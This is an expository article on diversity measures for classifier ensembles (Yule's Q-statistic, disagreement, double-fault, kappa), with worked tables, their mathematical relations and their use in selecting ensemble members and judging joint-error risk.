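# Diversity measures for classifier ensembles (Q-statistic, disagreement, double-fault) and their limits as guides to safety

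## What does it mean for two classifiers to fail together?

A classifier is a model that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels, such as "spam" or "not spam". An ensemble is a set of classifiers, called its members, and a rule that combines their outputs into one decision. Engineers build ensembles because the combined decision can be more accurate than any single member's, and because one member may catch another's mistakes. Both benefits depend on which inputs each member gets wrong. Skalak (1997) observed in *Prototype Selection for Composite Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* that combining members that all make the same errors cannot make the result more accurate.

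Diversity measures are statistics that describe the extent to which an ensemble's members err on different inputs. Three common ones, the Q-statistic, the disagreement measure and the double-fault measure, are all calculated from the same small table of counts for a pair of classifiers. Researchers have mostly used them to pick members for accurate ensembles. Using them as evidence that a system of several classifiers is safe would be more demanding, because the greatest danger comes from inputs on which the members err together.

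### Rules for combining members

Under majority vote, the ensemble outputs the label with the most votes. With three members and two labels, it fails on an input only if at least two members are wrong. With seven members, at least four must be wrong. When there are more than two labels, the correct label can win with less than half the votes if the wrong members split theirs among the other labels. Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, keep to the simpler case and count a vote as correct when more than half the members are correct.

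One of their illustrations shows how much the pattern of errors can affect a majority vote, even when the accuracy of each member stays the same. Seven classifiers are each right on 60 of 100 inputs. If they are identical, the vote is right on the same 60 inputs. If their errors are unrelated, the vote is right on about 71. If the 420 correct votes happen to be spread as evenly as possible, every input receives at least four of them, and the vote is right on all 100.

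The any-alarm rule suits systems meant to detect hazards. The system raises an alarm if at least one member does, so a hazard passes only if every member misses it. The drawback is that one mistaken member is enough to cause a false alarm on a harmless input.

Other systems act only when their members agree, and leave all other cases to a person or a cautious default. Disagreement then causes delay but no direct harm. Harm occurs when all the members give the same wrong label, because an operator cannot tell from the outputs alone whether they are all wrong or all right.

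### The right-or-wrong record and the two-by-two table

Measuring how often ensemble members err together requires test inputs with known correct labels. Each classifier scores 1 for every input it labels correctly and 0 for every input it gets wrong. Kuncheva and Whitaker call this record the "oracle" output because it requires already knowing the correct labels. The record omits how confident the classifier was and which wrong label it chose. If one classifier reads a handwritten 7 as a 1 and another reads it as a 9, both score 0.

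How similar two classifiers appear depends on the inputs used to compare them. In *The Random Subspace Method for Constructing Decision Forests*, Ho (1998) built ensembles of decision trees, which label an input through a sequence of splits on its features, and grew each tree until it fitted its training data perfectly. The trees therefore always agree on those data, and measuring their similarity there would very likely overestimate it. Random points far from any real data can make the trees look more different than they are on inputs that matter, because the boundaries between labels are arbitrary there. Ho instead used the separate test samples, assuming that they represented the problem well.

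Now suppose that two classifiers, A and B, have each labelled the same 1,000 test inputs. A is wrong on 100 of them and B is wrong on 100. On 40 inputs both are wrong. These three numbers fix the whole two-by-two table:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | N11 = 840 (810) | N10 = 60 (90) |
| **A wrong** | N01 = 60 (90) | N00 = 40 (10) |

The first digit after the N shows whether A is right (1) or wrong (0), and the second shows the same for B. The 40 inputs in the last cell are joint errors, meaning both classifiers get them wrong.

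The numbers in brackets are the counts expected if the errors were independent, meaning that an error by A carried no information about whether B errs. A and B each err on a tenth of the inputs, so independent errors would coincide on a tenth of a tenth, or 10 inputs in 1,000. The count in an actual test would typically differ from 10 by about three, so chance is not a plausible explanation for a count of 40.

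### Why the gap between 40 and 10 matters

If someone who already uses A adds B as a check, B catches 60 of A's 100 errors in the example. B's 90% accuracy does not mean it will catch 90 of them, because that figure is an average over all inputs, and the check matters only on the inputs that A gets wrong. B errs on 40% of those inputs, compared with less than 7% of the inputs that A gets right.

The effect of shared errors on a working system depends on the combination rule. Suppose the system follows the any-alarm rule. If all 1,000 inputs are hazards, 40 pass undetected, compared with the 10 expected if errors were independent. If all 1,000 are harmless, the overlap reduces false alarms to 160, from the 190 expected with independent errors.

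A similar difference appears in a system that acts only when the two classifiers agree and sends all other cases to a human reviewer. With two possible labels, A and B agree on 880 inputs and are wrong on 40 of those, or about 4.5%. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 820 inputs and be wrong on 10 of those, or about 1.2%. The pair with shared errors sends fewer cases to the reviewer (120 instead of 180), so it may well look better in daily use. With more than two labels, A and B might give different wrong labels on some of the 40 joint errors, and the system would send those to the reviewer too, but the table alone doesn't show how many there are.

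For majority vote the classical argument rests on independence. Skalak reports a result of Hansen and Salamon, who studied ensembles of neural networks in 1990: if every network errs less than half the time and the errors are independent, then adding networks steadily lowers the error of the vote. The reasoning is the same as for repeated tosses of a biased coin. If each of *L* members has error rate *e*, the probability that exactly *k* of them err on an input is

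C(*L*, *k*) · *e*^*k* · (1 − *e*)^(*L* − *k*),

where C(*L*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* members out of *L*. The vote fails when *k* is more than half of *L*, so one adds up those terms. For members that err 10% of the time, the vote errs on 2.8% of inputs with three members, 0.9% with five and 0.3% with seven.

These numbers assume that classifiers make independent errors, which is usually false. According to Skalak, Hansen and Salamon themselves acknowledged that networks rarely make independent errors. In *Adaptive Selection of Image Classifiers*, Giacinto and Roli warned that it may be very difficult to design an ensemble with uncorrelated errors for real image recognition.

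Independence alone also does not make joint errors rare. Skalak quotes the machine-learning researchers Ali and Pazzani as saying that uncorrelated errors are easy to get from less accurate models. If two classifiers each err on 300 of 1,000 inputs and their errors are independent, they share 90 errors on average. That is more than twice as many as A and B share, although the errors of A and B overlap far more than chance would produce. Ranking pairs by how strongly their errors are associated can therefore give the opposite order from ranking them by how often both classifiers are wrong. The Q-statistic measures association, double-fault measures joint errors, and disagreement counts the inputs on which exactly one classifier is right.

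### Where the three measures come from

The Q-statistic is much older than machine learning. In *Notes on the Theory of Association of Attributes in Statistics*, the British statistician George Udny Yule studied attributes that a thing either has or lacks, such as hairs on a plant. He wanted to know whether two such attributes occur together more often than chance would produce. In his textbook, *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, he argued that a rate observed within one group is of little use until one knows the corresponding rate in the whole population. For the same reason, a count of 40 joint errors means little until one has worked out that chance alone would produce 10.

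*An Introduction to the theory of statistics* traces Yule's coefficient of association to a paper he published in 1900. The coefficient is 0 when the attributes are independent, 1 when they are completely associated, and −1 when they are completely dissociated. Many other formulas would meet the same requirements, and Yule called this one "perhaps the simplest possible (though not necessarily the most advantageous)".

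"Right" and "wrong" are attributes of this kind, so the coefficient applies unchanged to pairs of classifiers. Kuncheva and Whitaker recall that they and their colleagues chose Yule's statistic over the ordinary correlation coefficient in 2000 because it was designed for two-by-two tables and is easier to calculate from them.

The disagreement measure appeared a few years earlier. Kuncheva and Whitaker credit it to Skalak's 1996 work and Ho's 1998 paper. Disagreement suited Skalak's work because he was trying to improve a given classifier by adding a complementary one that makes different errors. In his dissertation, the given classifier is a nearest neighbour classifier, which gives a new input the label of the most similar stored example. It stores every training example, and its complement stores only one for each label.

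Ho used a slightly different measure, "tree agreement", which is the share of test samples to which two trees give the same label, whether or not that label is correct. With two labels, this is equivalent to comparing right-or-wrong records, since exactly one tree is right whenever the two give different labels. With more labels, the two measures can differ. For example, one of Ho's data sets consists of the 26 letters of the alphabet. If two trees mistake the same letter for two different ones, they disagree by Ho's measure, but the two-by-two table records a joint error.

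Ho's measure of agreement compares two trees at a time, so Ho described a forest of 100 trees by averaging the measure over all 4,950 pairs. On the letter data, trees built on random subsets of the features agreed on 66% of the test samples on average, compared with 82% for trees built on random resamples of the training data. Kuncheva and Whitaker also average their pairwise measures over all pairs to describe larger ensembles.

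The double-fault measure arose because it is difficult to design classifiers that make independent errors. In *Design of effective neural network ensembles for image classification purposes*, Giacinto and Roli (2001) started with a large pool of neural networks, selected the subset whose errors were closest to independent, and tested it on remote-sensing images. According to Kuncheva and Whitaker, Giacinto and Roli selected the subset using a matrix that recorded, for each pair of networks, the share of inputs that both got wrong.

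By 2003 there were many measures of diversity, but no accepted definition of it to help choose between them. Kuncheva and Whitaker collected ten measures that year. Four of them, including the three described here, compare classifiers in pairs, and the other six score the whole ensemble at once. Kuncheva and Whitaker found it hard to say which of the ten best expresses the idea of diversity, and after their experiments they doubted that any would help much in building ensembles for real problems.

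## What do the Q-statistic, disagreement and double-fault each measure?

The Q-statistic, disagreement and the double-fault rate combine the four counts in the two-by-two table in different ways. If N is the total number of test inputs, the formulas are:

| Measure | Formula | Range | More diverse when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-statistic (Q) | (N11·N00 − N10·N01) / (N11·N00 + N10·N01) | −1 to 1 | lower |
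| Disagreement | (N10 + N01) / N | 0 to 1 | higher |
| Double-fault rate | N00 / N | 0 to 1 | lower |

Classifiers A and B each err on 100 of 1,000 inputs and share 40 of those errors, so N11 = 840, N10 = N01 = 60 and N00 = 40. Their disagreement is 120/1,000, or 0.12, and their double-fault rate is 40/1,000, or 0.04. Their Q-statistic is (N11·N00 − N10·N01)/(N11·N00 + N10·N01) = (33,600 − 3,600)/(33,600 + 3,600), or about 0.81.

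Disagreement is the share of inputs on which exactly one of the two classifiers is right, here 12%, and the double-fault rate is the share on which both are wrong, here 4%. Q, which isn't a share, is 0 whenever the two classifiers' errors are independent. Disagreement and the double-fault rate have no such fixed value, because the number of errors that coincide by chance depends on how many errors each classifier makes.

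### Averages over an ensemble

An ensemble of *L* members has *L*(*L* − 1)/2 pairs, and its score is usually the mean over all of them. *VICAL* (2026), for example, describes image-recognition ensembles by their average Q and average error correlation.

An average Q can hide large differences between pairs. Kuncheva and Whitaker give the counts for three classifiers, here called C, D and E, that are each right on 18 of 30 inputs. C and D share 8 errors, and their Q is 0.75. E shares only 2 errors with C (Q = −0.72) and 3 with D (Q = −0.50). The average Q is −0.16, which looks close to independence, although no pair is close to independent.

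For the same three classifiers, the average disagreement is 0.51, which is the probability that exactly one of a randomly chosen pair is right on a randomly chosen input. The average double-fault rate is 0.14, which is the probability that both are wrong. An average Q has no comparable meaning, because Q is a ratio of products and is not additive across pairs.

Some measures that score the whole ensemble are rescaled versions of average disagreement. The Kohavi-Wolpert variance measures how much the members' right-or-wrong results vary on the same input. Kuncheva and Whitaker prove that it equals the average disagreement multiplied by (*L* − 1)/(2*L*), so the two always give the same ranking of ensembles of the same size.

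### Q as a rescaled odds ratio

The odds of an event are the number of times it happens divided by the number of times it doesn't. When A is wrong, B is wrong 40 times and right 60 times, so the odds that B errs are 40/60, or about 0.67. When A is right, they are 60/840, or about 0.07. The odds ratio divides the first number by the second, which gives about 9.3. In general,

odds ratio = (N00/N01) / (N10/N11) = (N11·N00) / (N10·N01).

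The odds ratio is 1 when errors are independent and has no upper limit. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula for Q by N10·N01 gives

Q = (odds ratio − 1) / (odds ratio + 1).

Q is therefore the odds ratio rescaled to run from −1 to 1. A Q of 0.5 corresponds to an odds ratio of 3, a Q of 0.9 to 19, and a Q of 0.99 to 199, so small differences near the top of the scale represent large differences in association. *Ensembling Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports an average Q of 0.961 for six models that make predictions from tables of data. If every pair had that value, a model's odds of error would be about 50 times as high when another model was wrong as when it was right.

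Yule wanted a formula of this kind because simpler ones gave conflicting rankings. *On the Methods of Measuring Association Between Two Attributes* (Yule, 1912) compares vaccination and recovery among smallpox patients in Sheffield, in Leicester and at two London hospitals. In Sheffield, 95% of vaccinated patients recovered, compared with 50% of the unvaccinated. In Leicester, where the epidemic was mild, the figures were 99% and 88%. Leicester had the weakest association of the three when measured by the gap between recovery rates. But it ranked above the London hospitals when Yule compared the share of vaccinated people among survivors with their share among the dead. The London hospitals came first on a third index, which took the number of vaccinated survivors beyond what chance would predict and divided it by the total number of patients.

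These indices conflicted because the places differed in how many patients had been vaccinated and how many recovered. Q is the same whichever way one reads the table, at 0.90 for Sheffield, 0.86 for Leicester and 0.80 for the London hospitals. *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* notes that multiplying a whole row or column by any number leaves Q unchanged. Yule considered this property most important when one of the proportions was arbitrary. The share of vaccinated patients depended largely on how actively the authorities enforced the vaccination laws, and he did not want that to affect the measured association.

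The same property is a drawback when the attributes are right and wrong answers. Suppose the bottom row of A and B's table, where A is wrong, doubles from 60 and 40 to 120 and 80. Q is still 0.81, but the double-fault rate rises from 0.04 to 0.07. A classifier's error rate is usually one of the main things a user needs to know, and is seldom an arbitrary circumstance like Yule's vaccination rates.

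If engineers deliberately add more inputs of the kind that A gets wrong, the test set will exaggerate A's error rate, but Q will stay about the same as long as B is as accurate on the added failures as on the original ones. Adding inputs that both A and B get right increases only one cell of the table, so Q changes too. With another 1,000 of these inputs, Q rises to 0.91, disagreement falls to 0.06 and the double-fault rate falls to 0.02. A and B then look less diverse by Q and disagreement but more diverse by double-fault, although neither classifier has changed.

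By 1912 Yule himself preferred another coefficient. He valued Q for being quick to calculate, but regretted that it had no equally simple interpretation. His alternative, the coefficient of colligation, replaces the odds ratio in the formula with its square root, which gives 0.51 for A and B. If the inputs were reweighted so that each classifier was right on exactly half of them, with the odds ratio unchanged, B would be right on about 75% of the inputs that A gets right and about 25% of those that A gets wrong. The coefficient is the difference between these two shares.

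The two coefficients always rank tables in the same order, so the choice between them is a matter of convenience. Kuncheva and Whitaker recommended the average Q, partly because Q is 0 when the classifiers are independent.

### Error correlation and kappa

Two other common measures also compare the observed overlap with chance. The error correlation is the ordinary correlation coefficient between two classifiers' records of 1s and 0s:

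error correlation = (N11·N00 − N10·N01) / √(A right · A wrong · B right · B wrong),

where "A right" is the number of inputs that A gets right, and so on. For A and B it is 30,000/90,000, or 0.33. It has the same numerator as Q, and therefore the same sign. Kuncheva and Whitaker note that it is never further from 0 than Q is.

Kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced to measure agreement between human raters, starts from disagreement:

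kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected from independent errors).

With independent errors, A and B would disagree on 180 inputs. They disagree on 120, so kappa is 1 − 120/180, or 0.33. Kappa equals the error correlation whenever the two classifiers have the same error rate. Kuncheva and Whitaker's formula for a pair has a slightly different denominator, which changes the result only when the error rates differ. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) applied kappa, under the name "error consistency", to records of whether each answer was right, to compare image classifiers with people.

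Disagreement is corrected because its raw value depends heavily on accuracy. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) gives the numbers for two observers whose errors are independent. If both are 95% accurate, they are right or wrong together on 90.5% of the items, so disagreement is 0.095. If both are about 72% accurate, they are right or wrong together on 60%, so disagreement is 0.40.

Kappa still depends on accuracy to some extent. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) points out that it is undefined when neither classifier makes any errors, and that it cannot be high when the two accuracies differ substantially. If *d* is the gap between the accuracies, then by a derivation in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025), kappa cannot exceed

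(1 − *d*)² / (1 + *d*²).

For a gap of 30 percentage points, the upper limit is 0.45. This limit holds at any level of accuracy, but the actual maximum can be much lower for very accurate classifiers.

Suppose a strong classifier errs on 10 of 1,000 inputs and a weak one errs on 110, including 9 of the same 10. Kappa is only 0.13, and could be at most 0.15 at these error rates. The error correlation is 0.25. By both measures the pair looks fairly diverse, but the weak classifier is almost useless as a check on the strong one because it catches only one of the strong one's ten errors. Q is 0.98, which is a better warning in this case.

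A low kappa is defensible here, though, because if the weak classifier is the one that needs checking, the strong one catches 101 of its 110 errors. Yule described the design choice behind this difference and considered both options legitimate. A coefficient of association can reach 1 whenever one group lies entirely inside the other, as Q does, or only when the two groups are identical, as the error correlation and kappa do.

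Q can also reach −1 when the error correlation is only slightly negative. If two classifiers each err on 100 of 1,000 inputs and never on the same one, Q is −1 but the error correlation is −0.11. Accurate classifiers cannot have a strongly negative error correlation, because they are both right on most inputs.

### Four pairs compared

The measures can rank pairs of classifiers in opposite orders, as four example pairs show. Each pair labels 1,000 inputs, and its two classifiers have the same error rate. Pair 2 consists of classifiers A and B.

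| | Errors by each classifier | Shared errors | Shared errors expected by chance | Q | Disagreement | Double-fault rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pair 1** | 100 | 10 | 10 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.010 | 0.00 |
| **Pair 2** | 100 | 40 | 10 | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.040 | 0.33 |
| **Pair 3** | 10 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.49 |
| **Pair 4** | 400 | 100 | 160 | −0.50 | 0.60 | 0.100 | −0.25 |

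Pair 3 looks the least diverse and pair 4 the most diverse by Q, disagreement and kappa, but pair 3 has the fewest joint errors and pair 4 has twenty times as many. Pair 4's classifiers err so often that many of their errors coincide, though fewer than expected by chance.

The high Q for Pair 3 is informative because each of its classifiers catches only half of the other's errors, whereas each classifier in Pair 1 catches 90%. Adding the second classifier reduces the number of uncaught errors from 100 to 10 in Pair 1 and from 10 to 5 in Pair 3. A developer who already has one very accurate classifier may reasonably conclude from Pair 3 that a second one of the same kind adds little.

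Even so, Q does not measure how much the second classifier helps. Pair 4 has a lower Q than Pair 1, but its second classifier catches only 75% of the first one's errors. Pair 4's Q is negative because the second classifier does even worse on the inputs the first gets right, erring on half of them. This pattern counts as diversity, but errors on those inputs don't help anyone using the second classifier as a check.

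### How disagreement and double-fault depend on accuracy

A simple identity connects disagreement, the double-fault rate and accuracy. Classifier A errs on N01 + N00 inputs, and classifier B errs on N10 + N00. Together they make N10 + N01 + 2·N00 errors, since each joint error counts once for A and once for B. Dividing by 2N gives the mean of their error rates:

mean error rate = double-fault rate + ½ · disagreement.

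For A and B, this is 0.04 + 0.06 = 0.10. For Pair 4 it is 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.40.

The identity also holds for averages over a whole ensemble, because each member belongs to *L* − 1 pairs and so gets equal weight when we average over pairs. For C, D and E, the average double-fault rate of 0.14 plus half the average disagreement of 0.51 is 0.40, which matches their error rate of 12 in 30 inputs each. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (Kim, 2026) uses the identity in an audit of language-model ensembles.

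Disagreement can therefore rise either because the classifiers share fewer of their errors or because they make more errors. Only the first lowers the double-fault rate. From Pair 1 to Pair 4, disagreement rises by 0.42. If the mean error rate had stayed the same, the double-fault rate would have fallen by 0.21. But the mean error rate rises by 0.30, so the double-fault rate rises by 0.09.

Anyone who knows two classifiers' accuracies can therefore calculate their double-fault rate from their disagreement, and the reverse. Without the accuracies, disagreement doesn't determine how often both classifiers are wrong on the same case.

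### When the measures give the same ranking

If the error rates are fixed, the conflict between the three measures disappears. Suppose that A errs on *a* inputs, B errs on *b*, and they share *x* of these errors. The whole table then depends on *x*:

- N00 = *x*
- N01 = *a* − *x*
- N10 = *b* − *x*
- N11 = N − *a* − *b* + *x*

Adding one shared error, with *a* and *b* unchanged, increases N00 and N11 by one and decreases N01 and N10 by one. The double-fault rate rises and disagreement falls. The odds ratio rises because its numerator grows and its denominator shrinks, so Q rises too. The table is therefore less diverse by all three measures, and also by the error correlation and kappa. Yule required any coefficient of association to increase with the overlap when the totals are fixed.

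However, the measures change at different rates as shared errors increase. For two classifiers that each err on 100 of 1,000 inputs, increasing the shared errors from 10 to 20 raises Q from 0 to 0.44. Increasing them from 40 to 70 adds three times as many shared errors but raises Q only from 0.81 to 0.97. Q is much more sensitive near independence than where the overlap is already large.

The guarantee covers Q only if each classifier in one pair has the same error rate as its counterpart in the other. A pair that makes 50 and 150 errors has the same mean error rate as A and B. If it shares 36 errors, it is slightly more diverse than A and B by disagreement (0.13) and double-fault (0.036), but less diverse by Q (0.90). Disagreement and double-fault always rank pairs with the same mean error rate in the same order because, by the identity, a lower double-fault rate then means higher disagreement.

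Kuncheva and Whitaker observed both situations. They first listed all 563 ways in which three classifiers can each be right on 18 of 30 inputs. Error correlation, disagreement and double-fault produced the same ranking of these ensembles, and the ranking by average Q differed slightly. They then trained 14,700 ensembles of three classifiers on measurements of breast tumours, with no restriction on accuracy. The rankings by Q and disagreement were still nearly opposite, as expected, with a rank correlation of −0.97. The correlation was only −0.56 between disagreement and double-fault, and 0.65 between Q and double-fault.

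*Ensembling Tabular Foundation Models* takes a high average Q as a sign that the members seldom disagree, again on the condition that their error rates are similar. How often they disagree depends on how accurate they are. With a Q of 0.961, two classifiers disagree on about 7% of inputs if both err on 10%, and about 12% if both err on 40%.

### The limits that error rates set

The error rates of two classifiers also limit how many errors they can share. In a study of compressed language models, *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) proves limits on the share of inputs that two models both get right. The same argument applies to the inputs that both get wrong. If the error rates are *e*A and *e*B, then

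max(0, *e*A + *e*B − 1) ≤ double-fault rate ≤ min(*e*A, *e*B).

The upper limit holds because two classifiers cannot share more errors than the more accurate one makes. The lower limit is above 0 only when the error rates add up to more than 1. If one classifier errs on 60% of inputs and the other on 70%, they must share errors on at least 30%. Useful classifiers rarely err this often on ordinary data, but they may on unusually hard inputs.

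The classifiers in Pair 3 each err 1% of the time, so their double-fault rate cannot exceed 0.01, even if they always err together. Independent errors produce the same rate in Pair 1, where each classifier errs 10% of the time. A low double-fault rate may therefore be due to accuracy alone.

The limits also show how much the independence assumption can understate the risk of joint errors. If two classifiers each have error rate *e* and err independently, both err on a share *e*² of inputs. The upper limit is *e*, which is 1/*e* times as high. That is ten times as high for classifiers that err on 10% of inputs, and a hundred times as high for classifiers that err on 1%. As classifiers improve, joint errors become rarer, but multiplying the error rates can underestimate them by a larger factor.

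The disagreement between two classifiers is at least the difference between their error rates. If one errs on 1% of inputs and the other on 30%, their disagreement is at least 0.29, even if the weaker classifier repeats every error of the stronger one. High disagreement may therefore mean only that one classifier is much worse than the other.

### What happens when right and wrong trade places

If every right answer in the record became wrong and every wrong answer became right, Q, disagreement, the error correlation and kappa would stay the same, but the double-fault rate could change. N11 would swap with N00, and N10 with N01. This wouldn't affect Q, because its formula contains only the products N11·N00 and N10·N01, or disagreement, because it adds N10 and N01. The double-fault rate would become the share of inputs that both classifiers had originally got right.

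Applying the exchange to A and B produces two classifiers that are each right on 100 of 1,000 inputs and both wrong on 840. Q is still 0.81 and disagreement 0.12, but the double-fault rate rises from 0.04 to 0.84. Neither Q nor disagreement can distinguish a pair that is rarely wrong together from one that is wrong together most of the time.

Kuncheva and Whitaker credit the point about symmetry to Ruta and Gabrys (2001). If "right" and "wrong" are merely two symbols, swapping them should not change a measure of how different two records are. The double-fault rate does change, because it counts only the cases that both classifiers get wrong, so it is partly a measure of accuracy. Kuncheva and Whitaker cautioned that a diversity measure should not replace an estimate of the ensemble's accuracy, and noted that a low double-fault rate clearly favours accurate ensembles.

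The double-fault rate reflects both diversity and accuracy, so it doesn't suit a researcher who needs to separate the two to find out whether diversity explains an ensemble's success. It does suit an engineer who wants to know how often two hazard detectors fail together, because that depends on both. On a test set that contains only hazards, the double-fault rate is exactly the share of hazards that a two-member system misses under the any-alarm rule.

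It matters that the test set contains only hazards, because the two-by-two table doesn't separate missed hazards from false alarms. In a mixed test set, the 40 joint errors of A and B could be all missed hazards, all false alarms or a combination, and the table and the three measures would be the same. Hazard detectors therefore need one table for hazards and another for harmless inputs.

### Whether two wrong answers are the same

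All three measures use only whether each classifier was right or wrong, so none shows whether two wrong classifiers chose the same label. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) therefore counts matching and differing wrong answers separately. In its worked example, five models label three inputs, giving 30 comparisons between pairs. Both models give the same wrong label in 12 comparisons and different wrong labels in 7, so the average double-fault rate is 19/30, or 0.63. But if each pair acted only when its two models agreed, it would act on a wrong label in 12 of the 30 comparisons, or 40%.

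We should expect some wrong answers to match by chance. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) extends error consistency to allow for this. Its correction assumes that a model's wrong answers are spread evenly over the incorrect options. With four options, three of them incorrect, two independent wrong answers would match a third of the time, so about 13 of A and B's 40 joint errors would match by chance. A much higher number would suggest that the classifiers have more in common than finding the same inputs difficult, although questions with one especially tempting wrong option could also raise the number.

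"Disagreement" has a second meaning. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) defines it by comparing the predicted labels, as Ho's tree agreement does, instead of the right-or-wrong records. With more than two labels, this disagreement could range from 0.12 to 0.16 for A and B, depending on how many of their 40 joint errors involve different wrong labels. The identity with the mean error rate then no longer holds exactly.

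The label-based version can be calculated without the correct labels, so engineers can track it on live data, where the other measures are unavailable. However, it counts classifiers that give the same wrong label as agreeing, so monitoring label disagreement alone cannot reveal these shared errors.

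## How are the measures used to choose ensemble members?

Engineers can use diversity measures to decide which classifiers to combine. They train more classifiers than they need and keep a subset, which costs less to run than the full pool and can be more accurate. Ahmed (2017), in *The Role of Diversity in the Design of Multiple Classifier Systems*, observed that nearly all methods that explicitly use a diversity measure to build ensembles work this way. The procedure has five steps:

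1. Train a pool of classifiers. A common technique is bagging, which trains each classifier on a random resample of the training data.
2. Run every classifier on validation data, which are labelled inputs held back from training, and record where each one is right and wrong.
3. Calculate a diversity score for every pair of classifiers and store the scores in a matrix.
4. Search for the subset with the best average score, or with the best mix of diversity and accuracy.
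5. Measure the accuracy of the chosen ensemble on test data that played no part in the training or the search.

The last step is necessary because the winner of a search over many candidates usually owes part of its validation score to luck.

The search is difficult because the number of candidates grows exponentially with the size of the pool. A pool of N classifiers has 2^N − N − 1 subsets with at least two members, which is 57 for a pool of six and 1,048,555 for a pool of 20. A pool of 100 has about 2.5 × 10^17 subsets of 15. Scoring one candidate takes little compute, since it only requires averaging entries already in the matrix, but large pools have too many candidates to score them all. Most methods therefore examine only a small share.

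### An example with four classifiers

Suppose that four new classifiers, A, B, C and D, label 100 validation inputs. A errs on inputs 1–10, B on 1–5 and 11–15, C on 11–20, and D on 5–44. A, B and C are therefore each right on 90 inputs, and D is right on 60. The pairwise scores are:

| Pair | Shared errors | Disagreement | Q | Double-fault rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 5 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.05 |
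| A, C | 0 | 0.20 | −1.00 | 0.00 |
| A, D | 6 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| B, C | 5 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| B, D | 6 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| C, D | 10 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

An engineer who wants a majority vote of three has four ensembles to choose from, and each contains three of these pairs:

| Ensemble | Mean disagreement | Mean Q | Mean double-fault rate | Inputs on which the vote is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
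| A, B, C | 0.133 | 0.26 | 0.033 | 90 |
| A, B, D | 0.287 | 0.58 | 0.057 | 85 |
| A, C, D | 0.293 | 0.14 | 0.053 | 84 |
| B, C, D | 0.260 | 0.77 | 0.070 | 89 |

The ensemble of A, C and D has the highest mean disagreement and the lowest mean Q, but its vote is the least accurate. Its disagreement is high largely because D is a poor classifier. D errs alone on inputs 21–44, and each of those errors counts as diversity. The ensemble's mean Q is low because the −1 for A and C cancels the 1 for C and D, so the mean does not show that D repeats all of C's errors.

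A, B and C have the lowest mean double-fault rate, and their vote is the most accurate of the four. But this vote is right on only 90 inputs, the same number as A, B or C alone, so the engineer would gain no accuracy by using three classifiers instead of one. B shares half its errors with A and the other half with C, so the vote is wrong on exactly the inputs that B gets wrong.

The double-fault rate also ranks the other ensembles badly. The ensemble of B, C and D has the highest rate, but its vote is right on 89 inputs, more than either of the two ensembles with lower rates. All three of its members are wrong on inputs 11–15, and each of these inputs counts as a joint error for three pairs but as only one wrong vote.

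Choosing members directly by the accuracy of their vote on the validation data also leads to A, B and C. It also lets the engineer compare the result with the accuracy of a single classifier and see that the ensemble isn't worth building.

### Grouping classifiers that fail together

Giacinto and Roli developed some of the earliest selection methods. In *Automatic Design of Multiple Classifier Systems by Unsupervised Learning* (Giacinto and Roli, 1999), they looked for the largest subset of independent classifiers in a given pool. They and Fumera then developed a clustering-based version in *Design of effective multiple classifier systems by clustering of classifiers* (Giacinto, Roli and Fumera). They tested both methods on remote-sensing images and concluded that the selected ensembles were effective.

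In the clustering method Ahmed describes, the distance between two classifiers is the probability that they do not err together on a validation input, which is 1 minus their double-fault rate. Each classifier starts in its own group, and the algorithm repeatedly merges the two closest groups. The final ensemble consists of representatives from the different groups, so that it does not contain several classifiers with much the same errors.

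In the example, C and D are the closest pair, at a distance of 0.90. Merging them leaves three groups: A alone, B alone, and C with D. The clustering shows that D adds little to C, but not which of the two to keep. The choice matters because the vote is right on 90 inputs with C and 85 with D.

Like the double-fault rate, this distance depends on accuracy. Two classifiers that make exactly the same errors on 1% of inputs are 0.99 apart, while two that err independently on 20% each are 0.96 apart. The algorithm would merge the less accurate pair first, although keeping them separate would be more useful.

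### Kappa pruning

In 1997 Margineantu and Dietterich proposed a simpler method for ensembles built with AdaBoost, an algorithm that trains classifiers in sequence, giving more weight to the inputs that earlier ones got wrong. The method calculates kappa for every pair of classifiers, then adds pairs to the ensemble in order of increasing kappa until it reaches the intended size (summarised in Ferreira, Faria and colleagues, 2022, *An Evolutionary Approach for Creating of Diverse Classifier Ensembles*).

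Kappa here compares the labels two classifiers choose, rather than whether each label is correct, but the formula is otherwise the same. Kappa pruning needs no correct labels once the pool exists, but it can't distinguish useful diversity from bad classification. Suppose two labels are equally common, and two classifiers are each right on 90% of inputs with independent errors. They disagree on 18% of inputs, compared with 50% by chance, so their kappa is 0.64. A classifier that chose labels by tossing a coin would have a kappa of about 0 with every other member of the pool, so kappa pruning would select it first.

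AdaBoost gives some protection against this, since it trains each classifier to correct the others. The method seems to transfer poorly to other pools. Fawagreh, Gaber and Elyan (2015), in *An Outlier Detection-based Tree Selection Approach to Extreme Pruning of Random Forests*, report that it was uncompetitive for bagging. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Neural Network Ensembles against Deception*, used thresholds on diversity to screen candidate ensembles of neural networks. They found that a high average kappa helped identify bad ensembles, but a low one did not ensure the best accuracy.

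### Forward and backward search

Greedy forward search builds an ensemble one member at a time:

1. Start with the classifier that is most accurate on the validation data.
2. For each remaining classifier, calculate the score of the ensemble that would result from adding it.
3. Add the classifier that gives the best score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the ensemble reaches the intended size.

Backward search starts with the whole pool and removes one classifier at a time. To choose 15 members from 100, forward search scores 1,295 candidates and backward search scores 4,930. The score can be a diversity measure, the accuracy of the vote, or a combination of the two.

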